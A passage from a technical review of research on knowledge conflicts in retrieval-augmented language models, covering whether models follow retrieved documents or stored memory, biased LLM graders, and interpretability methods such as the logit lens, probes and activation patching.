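| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 41 |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

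The document-alone condition is the closest to an ordinary RAG prompt. In that condition, most of the models followed the document however well known the fact was. The exception was Llama, which followed the document on 94.7% of questions about the most obscure subjects but only 72.0% of those about the best known.

Fame also mattered for other models once they had given their own answers. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of the obscure questions and 71.0% of the well-known ones, and Claude's figures were almost the same. Telling GPT-5.5 its previous answer in a single message had no such effect, and it still followed the document 98.2% of the time. An agent that drafts an answer before it searches might therefore be less likely to accept what it finds than a system that always searches first. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because only the longer conversation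 also included a warning that the sources disagreed.

DeepSeek followed the document in only 53.4% of its replies in that condition, partly because 25.5% matched neither answer. It kept its own answer about 21% of the time, which gives a memorisation ratio (its own answers as a share of replies that matched either answer) of about 28%.

Replies of this kind also affect the last column. Jeripity Venkata gives higher overall rates there, such as 11.8% for Gemini and 7.6% for Claude, but the breakdown by popularity implies that these leave out replies that matched neither answer. Gemini's 11.8% is 6 of the 51 replies that matched one of the answers, while the table above uses all 100 replies. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) warns that if two instructions lead to differently formatted replies, and the scoring method handles one format better, the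 scores cannot show how much the instruction changed the model's use of the document. Here the effect on the three commercial models is probably too large for scoring to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

The study has other limits. It has one author and used one-sentence documents and questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Some of the false sentences were absurd, including one that named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the stored answers were wrong and some may have been guesses. This matters for Llama at least, because in the single-message version it followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong unaided and on 56.6% of those it had got right. The study also did not compare fluent documents with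 substituted ones, so its explanation of the earlier disagreement still rests on Xie and colleagues' experiment.

### A replication on 31 models

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) examined how far such results depend on the model and the prompt. They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, who had also linked the choice between sources to particular attention heads. The basic prompt is a statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues ran the experiment on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), and extended it to the other facts in ParaConflict.

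Larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and this tendency. Part of that correlation arises because small models often had no stored answer to give. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt. The size effect was weaker but still present for facts that most of the models had stored, with correlations of 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, compared with about 0.8 for book authors and company founders.

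The frequency of a fact had a less consistent effect. Of the 31 models, 17 were clearly more likely to give the real capital for countries that people write about more often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much text may store even rarely mentioned capitals firmly. They also note that they had to estimate frequency from public text, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

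How often a fact changes may also affect whether a document changes a model's answer. Augenstein reports that a contradicting document is less likely to do so when the fact varies over time or between viewpoints than when it never changes. That is unwelcome for RAG, which people often use to supply recent facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but for a film, that number may reflect the activity of Wikidata's editors more than any change in who directed it.

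Irrelevant text had large and inconsistent effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of a mid-sized Pythia model's answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93%. In a small Ministral-3 model, similar text lowered the share by 39 points. Replacing the single sentence with a coherent paragraph had a more predictable effect, raising the share in all 31 models, typically by 19 points. But simply repeating the bare sentence once brought the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model, which supports the suspicion that coherent paragraphs work partly by repeating the claim.

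A model can follow a statement in its prompt without understanding it. When the prompt said that the capital of Poland is *not* London, the smallest Pythia model chose London about as often as it did without the "not", so it was probably just copying the city's name. Adding "not" made the largest Pythia model choose the named city 42 percentage points less often.

The biggest swings came from the wording of the question. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B never favoured the real capital over the false one. When the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favoured the real capital 95.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum swing of 80 points, but its results include the 95-point swing for Qwen3-14B. The rates for GPT-2 models changed by 7 to 16 points. A rate measured with a single wording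 may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model.

These swings may not carry over to chatbots in everyday use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. When they let the models write an answer, they allowed only ten tokens, which gave reasoning models no room to reason. Their method compares models fairly under identical prompts, but it tests some of them under conditions they weren't designed for.

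### How training shifts the balance

Training can make a model rely more on documents or on memory, and several results suggest that the model comes to rely more on whichever source makes the training examples easier. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 with passages of varying quality. When the passages always contained the answer, the model learned to rely on them. The less often they contained it, the more the model later ignored documents that contradicted its memory.

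During instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the model's reliance on the prompt can first rise and then fall. Goyal and colleagues (2024) call this pattern context-parametric inversion. As *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises their explanation, reliance falls because some training examples have answers the model already knows, and training on them strengthens recall.

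Suppose one training example pairs a passage about Paris with a question about the capital of France. The model can answer correctly from the passage or from memory, so the example doesn't particularly favor using the passage. Another example asks about a company's internal holiday policy, which the model can learn only from the passage. If the model masters the second kind early, those examples soon stop changing its weights much. Examples like the one about Paris could then supply most of the remaining updates, and the model could start to rely less on the prompt.

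Examples that require reading seem to be scarce. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few of them in three instruction-tuning datasets. Marking those examples with a special indicator during training improved the models' performance on tasks that depend on the prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of later training and found no consistent direction of change in how often they gave stored answers. In Qwen3, the training lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 13 percentage points. The Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave stored answers 21 points more often than the base versions, while the Reasoning versions gave them 5 points less often. Individual results varied far more, with a fall of 60 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on book authors and a rise of 62 for the Ministral-3 Instruct model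 of the same size. These results are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, because a before-and-after comparison would miss a rise and fall during training.

How a model was trained also affects how much it relies on the prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. On string and bitwise operations, models trained with longer prompts relied more on the examples and did worse when those examples contradicted the rule. On a simple arithmetic task, prompt length made no difference. The paper proposes that models come to depend on the prompt when copying a pattern from it is easier than learning the rule. The tasks involve rules rather than facts, so the result is only indirect evidence about RAG. Jeripity Venkata also cites a study that varied how often facts were repeated in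 the training data and how consistent they were. It found that models rely on memory for facts they hold with high confidence and on the prompt for new ones.

Researchers can also train a model on conflicts. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to T5's training set, its memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. Bi and colleagues trained models to prefer replies that followed the document over replies from memory, and Qwen2-7B's ratio on single-fact ConFiQA questions fell from 65.4% to 13.5%.

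Such training can have side effects. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter replies explain only part of the loss, since the score also fell among replies of similar length. Training on swapped answers also carries a risk, because it rewards a model for repeating false documents.

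### Graders with stored answers of their own

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge free-form replies against a reference answer. In a conflict test, the reference may be the document's false answer, which can also conflict with what the judge model has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judge only had to decide whether a reply matched the reference.

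On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of replies correctly with the original references and 49.8% with random replacements. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 85.2% for the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, and from 98.6% to 49.3% for the version that doesn't. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own mistaken answer. The judges could evidently do the task but had trouble when the reference contradicted their stored knowledge.

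The judges' most common mistake was marking a reply wrong when it matched the false reference. In a conflict benchmark, this error would make the tested model appear to follow the document less often than it did. Popular replacement names caused more errors than obscure ones. Facts that change quickly caused fewer errors than stable ones, the reverse of the pattern Augenstein reports for models answering questions.

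Prompting helped only partly. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 when the replacement was a plausible answer.

The main conflict results above mostly avoid this problem, because the researchers matched text, compared the probabilities of two answers or offered multiple choice. Text matching also misclassifies some replies, however. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 replies that their scoring had classed as neither answer after an ordinary swap, and found that about a fifth were variants of one of the two answers, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. Researchers who need a model to judge free-form replies can first run Lee and colleagues' swap test on it. On SciQ, GPT-5 would have done well on this test, and GPT-4o would have done no better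 than chance.

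## Finding the retrieved evidence in a model's hidden states

When a model answers 1979 although the retrieved document says 1980, researchers examine its hidden states with the logit lens or probes to check whether it encoded 1980. Both methods have found correct answers that models did not give, but it is harder to show that the models could have used them.

### The logit lens, step by step

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own output step to the hidden state $h_l$ after any layer $l$:

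$$z_l = W_U \,\mathrm{LN}(h_l), \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(z_l)$$

Here LN is the model's final rescaling, and the rows of the matrix $W_U$ are the vocabulary vectors, such as $w_{1979}$ and $w_{1980}$. The result $z_l$ gives every token a score, and $p_l$ gives the probability each token would have if the model stopped after layer $l$.

For the right to buy question, a researcher runs the prompt once, saves the hidden state at the final token after each layer, applies the formula to each state and records the rank of 1980, the document's answer. In an invented example, the scores after layer 20 are 9 for 1980 and 7 for 1979, so 1980 is about 7.4 times as probable. After the last layer, the scores are 10 for 1980 and 11 for 1979, so 1979 is now more probable.

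The lens can miss information. During training, $W_U$ acts only on the last layer's states, so an earlier layer may represent 1980 in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. A low rank at layer 20 therefore doesn't prove that the date is missing there.

### Probes, and the gap between a probe and an answer

A probe can learn to read information in such a form. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and turns it into a probability:

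$$P(\text{yes} \mid h_l) = \sigma(w \cdot h_l + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on many prompts with known labels, save the hidden states, and adjust $w$ and $b$, but not the model's own weights, until the predictions fit the labels. They then measure the probe's accuracy on prompts they did not use to fit it.

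This kind of probe needs a fixed list of labels, such as "yes" and "no" or the numbers of the documents in a prompt. The answer to a RAG question can be almost any name or date, so the logit lens is often easier to use there.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used probes on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In their main test, each prompt stipulated a claim contrary to common sense, such as "smoking prevents lung cancer", and the correct answer followed from that claim. The test resembles a context-memory conflict, although it involved no search system.

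The probe was trained only on questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense, and then frozen. Because both supported the same answer, the probe could have learned to follow either one. A probe that followed common sense would have gotten nearly every question in the main test wrong, but this one got about 97% right. The models' own answers were right only about half the time.

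Ding and Zhang measure the difference as

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy of the model's answers. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the probe scored 0.975 and the answers 0.475, so $\Delta = 0.50$. On 80 questions, that means 78 correct predictions from the probe and 38 correct answers from the model. Even if the probe was right on all 38 of the questions that the model answered correctly, it was also right on 40 that the model got wrong. A positive gap is therefore the smallest possible share of questions on which the probe succeeds and the model fails.

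A probe can be right on questions that the model gets wrong even when the gap between their accuracies is zero. If each gets 70 of 100 questions right, the probe could be right on all 30 that the model gets wrong.

The gap stayed near 0.5 in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Ding and Zhang chose each probe's layer without looking at the main test questions, and probes at two layers fixed in advance still scored above 91%. The logit lens scored only 50–58% on the same task, so the probes apparently detected information that the output step could not yet turn into an answer.

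Other checks are less reassuring. Ding and Zhang also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, and it scored 30 to 36 points below the probe trained on the real labels. The gap is clear, but it implies that the shuffled-label probe still reached roughly 61–70%, so 50% may be the wrong baseline. They also acknowledge that the main test's labels partly depend on the question's format, which the probe might have learned instead of the answer.

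To address this, they wrote controlled questions that separate cause from correlation. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B got all of these right, but so did the model itself. The result therefore supports the probe only in a setting with no gap between what the model encoded and what it answered. Probes also transferred poorly between phrasings of the questions, averaging 67% accuracy.

Some of the better evidence that the models had the information comes from their answers rather than from a probe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when it had to answer yes or no to whether one thing caused another, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. The second question is slightly different and perhaps easier, but a model that had not processed the stipulation at all could hardly have scored 99%.

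### Correct answers that lead and then lose

Ma and colleagues' logit-lens count provides the most direct evidence about retrieved documents. In 282 of 500 conflict questions, the correct answer led at some layer but did not become the output. It took the lead in the middle layers and lost it later in 154 of those cases, and lost it only at the last layer in the other 128 (about 45%). In the footballer example, the new club similarly fell behind the old one in Qwen3-8B's last few layers.

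Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to feed-forward layers that add stored facts late in the computation. The count alone can't establish this cause, and there are several reasons to be cautious about the count itself.

Ma and colleagues found that the correct answer ranked first at some layer in 56% of cases, but many other words may do so too. A model with 32 layers might have a dozen different top-ranked words before it settles on an answer. A word chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would almost never be among them, but if the passage also mentions 1974 and 1988, those years might be. A fair comparison would measure how often other dates or names from the same passage rank first at some layer, which Ma and colleagues don't report. The 56% would be impressive if that rate were 5%, but would mean little if it were 50%.

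The 282 cases were also drawn only from the model's errors, and Ma and colleagues describe them as more than 56% of those errors. The final output in an error case is wrong, so any correct answer that takes the lead must later lose it. The same analysis on questions the model answered correctly would show how often a wrong answer takes the lead and then loses it. If that happens just as often, changes of leader may be an ordinary part of how the model reaches an answer, as Ma and colleagues allow for some of their cases.

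The lens also doesn't show where a word came from. A model whose stored answer is 1979 may also have some memory of 1980, which could put 1980 in first place even without the document. Running the question again without the document would test this. If 1980 still led at layer 20, the evidence that the model took 1980 from the document and then lost it would be much weaker.

The wrong answer may not come from memory either. Ma and colleagues plot one case in which the model was asked how many episodes season 5 of the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* had. The correct number led in the middle layers, but the model answered 5, which it could have copied from the question.

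These objections do more damage to the 56% rate than to the claim that models sometimes encode a correct answer and then lose it.

### Knowing where the evidence is

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) called this kind of failure "know but don't tell" in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, an earlier study of models that had trouble using evidence from long prompts. In one test, the prompt contained 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to give the second identifier of a pair when it received the first. Because the identifiers were random, the model could not have learned them in training. In the other test, the prompt contained 30 documents, one of which held the answer to a question.

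The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer. Each probe predicted the *position* of the right pair or document, such as "document 17", from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time for the pairs and about 3% for the documents.

With the pairs, the best probe identified the right pair's position almost perfectly, wherever it was, even when the model's answer was wrong. With the documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers at every position, in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Evidence in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate. The model answered correctly less often when the probes did best at a later layer.

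Lu and colleagues concede, though, that finding the relevant document is different from encoding its contents. A hidden state could mark document 17 as relevant without containing any trace of 1980. The failure might then be in encoding the evidence rather than in integrating it.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. The probe has to pick one of 100 positions, while the model has to reproduce a 32-character identifier exactly. The probe's score also comes from its best layer, whereas the model has only one final output. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore doesn't measure how often the model encoded the answer but didn't output it.

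### Signs of conflict and relevance

Hidden states can also show whether a document conflicts with what the model has learned. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* tested models on pairs of statements, one that agreed with the model's stored knowledge and one that contradicted it. In a plot made with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions, the hidden states for the two kinds of statement formed separate groups. Adding irrelevant text made the groups harder to tell apart.

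They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The table shows the results for Qwen models of four sizes, with a dash where a model has no such layer.

| After layer | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.252 | 0.324 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.315 | 0.545 | 0.318 |
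| 8 | 0.221 | 0.324 | 0.232 | 0.458 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.246 | 0.474 | 0.663 |
| 32 | – | 0.432 | 0.655 | 0.480 |
| 64 | – | – | – | 0.698 |

In every model the divergence is greatest at the deepest layer listed, but it does not rise steadily. It falls from 0.545 to 0.232 between layers 4 and 8 in the 8B model, and from 0.663 to 0.480 between layers 16 and 32 in the 32B model. According to the paper, this pattern arises because conflict is an abstract property that a model represents only after processing the meaning of the text. That fits the overall rise but not the early peak in the 8B model.

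The paper also describes the two groups as linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary could divide them. A t-SNE map can't show this, because the method distorts distances to fit the data into two dimensions. The paper's main probe doesn't show it either, because it has three layers and can draw curved boundaries. A smaller probe with two layers and 200 training examples reached 56%, against 87% for the main probe with 1,000. If the groups lay far apart, 200 examples would probably have been enough for a better result.

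The main probe detects conflicts fairly well. It was trained on statements from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts before and after deliberate edits. Its accuracy was 97–98% on held-out MQuAKE statements, 83–87% on FaithEval, 84–89% on ConFiQA and 80–83% on a version of the SQuAD reading test. The lower scores on the other datasets suggest that part of what it learned was specific to MQuAKE.

Most edited facts are false, so the probe may respond to implausible claims in general rather than to conflicts with a particular model's memory. The right to buy question could separate the two explanations, because the statement that the scheme began in 1980 is true but contradicts the model's stored answer. Even a perfect conflict detector would show only that something in the document disagreed with the model's memory, not that the model had encoded the document's answer. Detecting a conflict can still be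 useful, and the same paper uses the detector as one part of a correction method.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) compared the hidden state at the last prompt token when the same question came with no document, a relevant one, a distracting one on a similar topic, or a random one. Random documents changed the state most. Relevant documents usually left it close to where it was without a document, even though they contain useful information.

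The large shifts in hidden states coincided with refusals. With a random document in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined to answer about 98% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, including nearly all of those it could answer without a document. The base model, which has no instruction tuning, declined only 4% of the questions it could answer without a document, and random documents barely changed its hidden states. Much of the shift therefore seems to represent a decision to refuse, and instruction tuning made refusals far more common.

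In Llama 4, hidden states with a relevant document were far from the no-document states in the earlier layers, then moved back towards them in the later ones. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers increasingly favour parametric knowledge and weaken the document's influence. This would fit the late losses in Ma and colleagues' count.

But the distance between two states is a poor measure of how much a document mattered. When given a relevant document, Gemma answered 65% of the TriviaQA questions it had previously got wrong, even though its final states moved only a little. A linear probe could still separate the relevant-document states from the no-document states almost perfectly. They were closer together, at an average distance of 0.31 from the probe's dividing line, compared with 0.78 when the document was random. This may be because the last state mainly has to determine the next word.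 Two prompts that both lead to an answer may need similar states, even if the answers differ, while a refusal starts with quite different words. States could therefore converge in the later layers even if the model still gives the document's answer.

### Reading conflicts during long reasoning

A conflict can arise at any step of a model's reasoning, so a single reading at the end of the prompt may miss it. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take both images and text, using more than 7,500 reasoning traces on questions with a deliberate conflict. The conflict was between the image and the text, the image and the model's memory, or the text and the model's memory (a context-memory conflict). They trained probes to classify, at each token the model generated, whether it was relying on contradictory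 information and, if so, which kind.

When the researchers scored each passage of the trace by its most suspicious token, linear probes reached an AUC of 93.2–98.8%. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Probes with several layers did little better overall. In the two 7B models, the signal was strongest around layers 15–22 and weakened in the final layers, but in the 11B model it remained strong at layer 39.

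Scores for individual tokens were much lower. Tang and colleagues report that the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens that belonged to a conflict and raised a false alarm on 11.3% of the others. Because only 4–7% of all tokens belonged to a conflict, only about one flagged token in four to six would be correct at those rates. A warning system based on such a probe would therefore need to combine tokens into longer passages.

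The labels are another weakness. An automated system based on a language model marked the conflicts by reading the tested model's output. If the tested model writes that the text describes a car as red although the picture shows a blue one, the conflict is already stated in the output, and a probe may only be detecting that the model is writing about a disagreement. Such a probe wouldn't help with a model that encodes 1980, never mentions it and answers 1979.

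### The next word or the final answer

The same problem affects probes that seem to detect a model's answer before the model gives it. A hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to produce its next word. If that word is the answer, a probe may detect the word without showing that the model had settled on an answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer. They had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning on artificial puzzles with several possible answers and kept only the puzzles it solved. In that reasoning, they found the places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At these places, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer.

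The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Its accuracy was also near chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who probed only one token before the answer could easily have concluded that the answer was already determined.

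The result was reversed with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, where the final answer was easier to read from the hidden states than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe at the same time, so they can't say which made the difference. They also tried to test whether the readable information affected the answers, but those experiments failed their own checks.

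When testing for an integration failure, the position at which a probe is applied matters. Suppose the model has to give only a year and is about to write 1979. If a probe finds 1980 at that point, it can't simply be detecting the next word. But if the model is about to write "The document gives 1980, but the scheme began in 1979", a probe applied just before the first date could find 1980 simply because it is the next word.

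### Readable information that a model may not use

Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the hidden state contains the information. Suppose a hidden state contains both a document's date and its word count. A probe might read either one accurately, but later layers may ignore one or both.

Researchers questioned what a probe's accuracy shows well before they applied probes to RAG. According to Han and colleagues, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study the middle layers of neural networks. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test whether a probe could do just as well with arbitrary labels. If it could, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Later researchers, including Elazar and colleagues in 2021, developed amnesic probing, in which they remove the readable information from the hidden states and see whether the model's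 behaviour changes. Shuffled labels, like those of Ding and Zhang, help check whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels, but they don't test whether the model uses the information.

A removal test on very small models shows how large the gap can be between the information that can be decoded from a model's hidden states and the information the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to complete sequences of nested brackets. After "([{", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". To choose it, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

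Probes could read several facts about each sequence from the hidden states, including its depth, which is the number of brackets still open (three in the example). In harder versions of the task, the probe's depth estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true values. Yet removing the directions the probe relied on did not lower the models' accuracy. Removing a few directions that encoded the distance between brackets also had almost no effect, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially.

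By contrast, blocking a single attention link, from the closing position to its matching open bracket, reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. The models depended on retrieving the right bracket and apparently not on the nesting depth that the researchers had easily decoded with probes.

In further experiments, however, Sharma and colleagues found that the same directions help determine where attention goes, so the models may use depth and distance in a way that the first test didn't measure. The models are also thousands of times smaller than those in RAG systems, and the task depends on finding one earlier token. The experiment shows that a readable fact can have little direct effect on the output, but not that this happens to a retrieved date in a large model.

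Ding and Zhang got mixed results with larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction they associated with the answer to a causal question erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions with opposite answers. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, which suggests that the predictions depended on the direction they had identified. But when they shifted the hidden state along that direction, the model's yes-or-no answers barely changed, and accuracy moved by at most 2.5 points.

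Replacing the whole hidden state had a larger effect. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, Ding and Zhang copied in the state from a matching question that agreed with common sense, which corrected 57% of the answers. But they made the swap at layer 27, and the model has only 28 layers. A state copied in so late contains nearly everything that determines the other question's answer, so the model may have just repeated that answer. The swap therefore doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly from the information already in its own hidden state.

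## Tracing how a retrieved passage reaches the answer

Activation patching can test whether an answer depends on the information a probe finds. To apply it to a retrieved document, researchers run the model twice, changing only the answer in the document, and copy vectors from one run into the other. Causal tracing repeats the patch at many layers and token positions to map where the document's answer affects the output.

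### A swapped answer and a patched vector

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to retrieved documents. For the question of what the capital of Sweden is, the procedure goes as follows:

1. **Original run.** The model answers with a document that gives the true answer: "In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden."
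2. **Swapped run.** The researcher replaces "Stockholm" with "Milan", runs the model again and saves its internal vectors.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher repeats the original run but, at one layer and one token position, inserts the vector saved from the swapped run.

Each run gets a score that compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{swapped answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

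$Y$ is negative when the model favours Stockholm, positive when it favours Milan, and 0 when the two are equally probable. The total effect (TE) is the change in $Y$ caused by the swap in the document. The indirect effect (IE) is the change caused by the single patch.

$$\text{TE} = Y_{\text{swapped}} - Y_{\text{original}}, \qquad \text{IE} = Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{original}}$$

The table works through an invented case. Only the 0.84 and the 0.95 are real results, from the model that Farahani and Johansson studied.

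| Run | P(Stockholm) | P(Milan) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.01 | −4.43 |
| Swapped | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.86 |
| Patched | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The total effect is 3.86 − (−4.43) = 8.29. The patch raises $Y$ from −4.43 to 0, so its indirect effect is 4.43, or 53% of the total.

The percentages for different vectors need not add up to 100, so this result doesn't mean that 53% of the document's influence passes through this one vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that patching every state through which the changed input can reach the output always reproduces the total effect exactly. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the vector for the city's name. If the name is a single token, patching it there restores 100% of the effect in any model, so a causal map becomes informative only in deeper layers. Patching can also restore more than 100%. In one of seven models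 the paper tested on judging sentiment, patching an adjective and a verb restored about 120% of the total effect.

The result also depends on which run receives the patch. Suppose the researcher inserts the vector from the original run into the swapped run, and $Y$ falls only from 3.86 to 2.86, an effect of 1.00 rather than 4.43. This could happen if several vectors carried "Milan". Inserting one of them into the original run would be enough to produce the larger effect, but replacing one in the swapped run would leave the others in place.

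*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two measurements differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the vector's effect depends on the rest of the model. Here that term is 1.00 − 4.43 = −3.43. When GPT-2 medium had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the two directions of patching produced rankings of its attention heads with a correlation of only 0.15. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differed by a single word. Farahani and Johansson's swap also changes very little of the prompt, which should keep the disagreement small.

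### Copying in ATLAS

Farahani and Johansson studied ATLAS, which Izacard and colleagues introduced in 2023 and trained together with its own search system. Its encoder reads the question and the document, and its decoder writes the answer. In their main experiments, Farahani and Johansson left out the search and wrote each document from a template, such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]." They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the document, so every swapped document contradicted a correct stored answer. That left 1,246 questions across 27 templates, with 3 to 101 questions per template.

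ATLAS relied more on the document than on memory. Farahani and Johansson divided the questions by whether the model kept the true answer after the swap, and the total effects over all questions were similar to those for the questions where it switched. The filter rules out ignorance of the true answer as the reason for switching. They also report a large difference in total effect between the two groups, but this adds little because they defined the groups by whether the answer changed.

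The causal traces covered 11 groups of tokens, including the question, the document's subject ("Sweden") and its object (the city). Patching the object tokens had by far the largest effect, and the effects at other positions were close to zero. This had to happen in the first layers, because the swap changes only the object. But the effect mostly stayed at those tokens in later layers too, so the model seems to carry the city's name forward without relying much on the surrounding words.

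Farahani and Johansson then patched attention and feed-forward outputs separately, six consecutive layers at a time. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had more effect than attention. When they patched a hidden state but held the later feed-forward outputs at their unpatched values, much of the copying disappeared. They speculate that these layers translate the copied word from the encoder's format into one the decoder can use. The result itself complicates the view of feed-forward layers as a store of competing facts, since in ATLAS they also helped carry the document's answer.

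ATLAS did not copy from every document. The table shows its answers to the question about Sweden's capital with four other documents.

| Document | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became well-known since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |

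Adding "in Sweden" to a sentence that never mentions a capital made ATLAS answer Milan. In this example at least, the model appears to have matched names regardless of how the sentence related them.

To study this relevance judgement more widely, Farahani and Johansson kept the swapped answer in the document and added random noise to the vectors for either the subject or the relation (the words that link subject and object, such as "the capital of"). They restored the clean vectors one place at a time and measured how far $Y$ moved back towards the swapped answer. The subject and the relation mattered about equally. Restoring the subject and relation tokens had the most effect in the early layers, and the effect shifted to the object tokens in later layers. Farahani and Johansson conclude that ATLAS first judges whether a document is relevant and then extracts the answer.

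But the noise allows another explanation. If the vector for "Sweden" is unreadable, the model may never encode Milan as the capital *of Sweden*. It would then have no relevant claim to use, so the failure would be in encoding the claim rather than in assessing its relevance.

The main patterns held when Farahani and Johansson used documents from ATLAS's own search system, but they used only documents that mentioned the subject and the object once each. The results could differ for a web page that repeats a date in several places.

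The study is also more informative about cases where a document changes the answer than about cases where it doesn't. When ATLAS keeps its stored answer, the swap barely moves $Y$, so the total effect is close to zero and percentages of it mean little. To find an integration failure, a researcher would have to show that the swapped answer is present in the hidden states and then locate the point where it stops affecting the output.

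### From ATLAS to chat models

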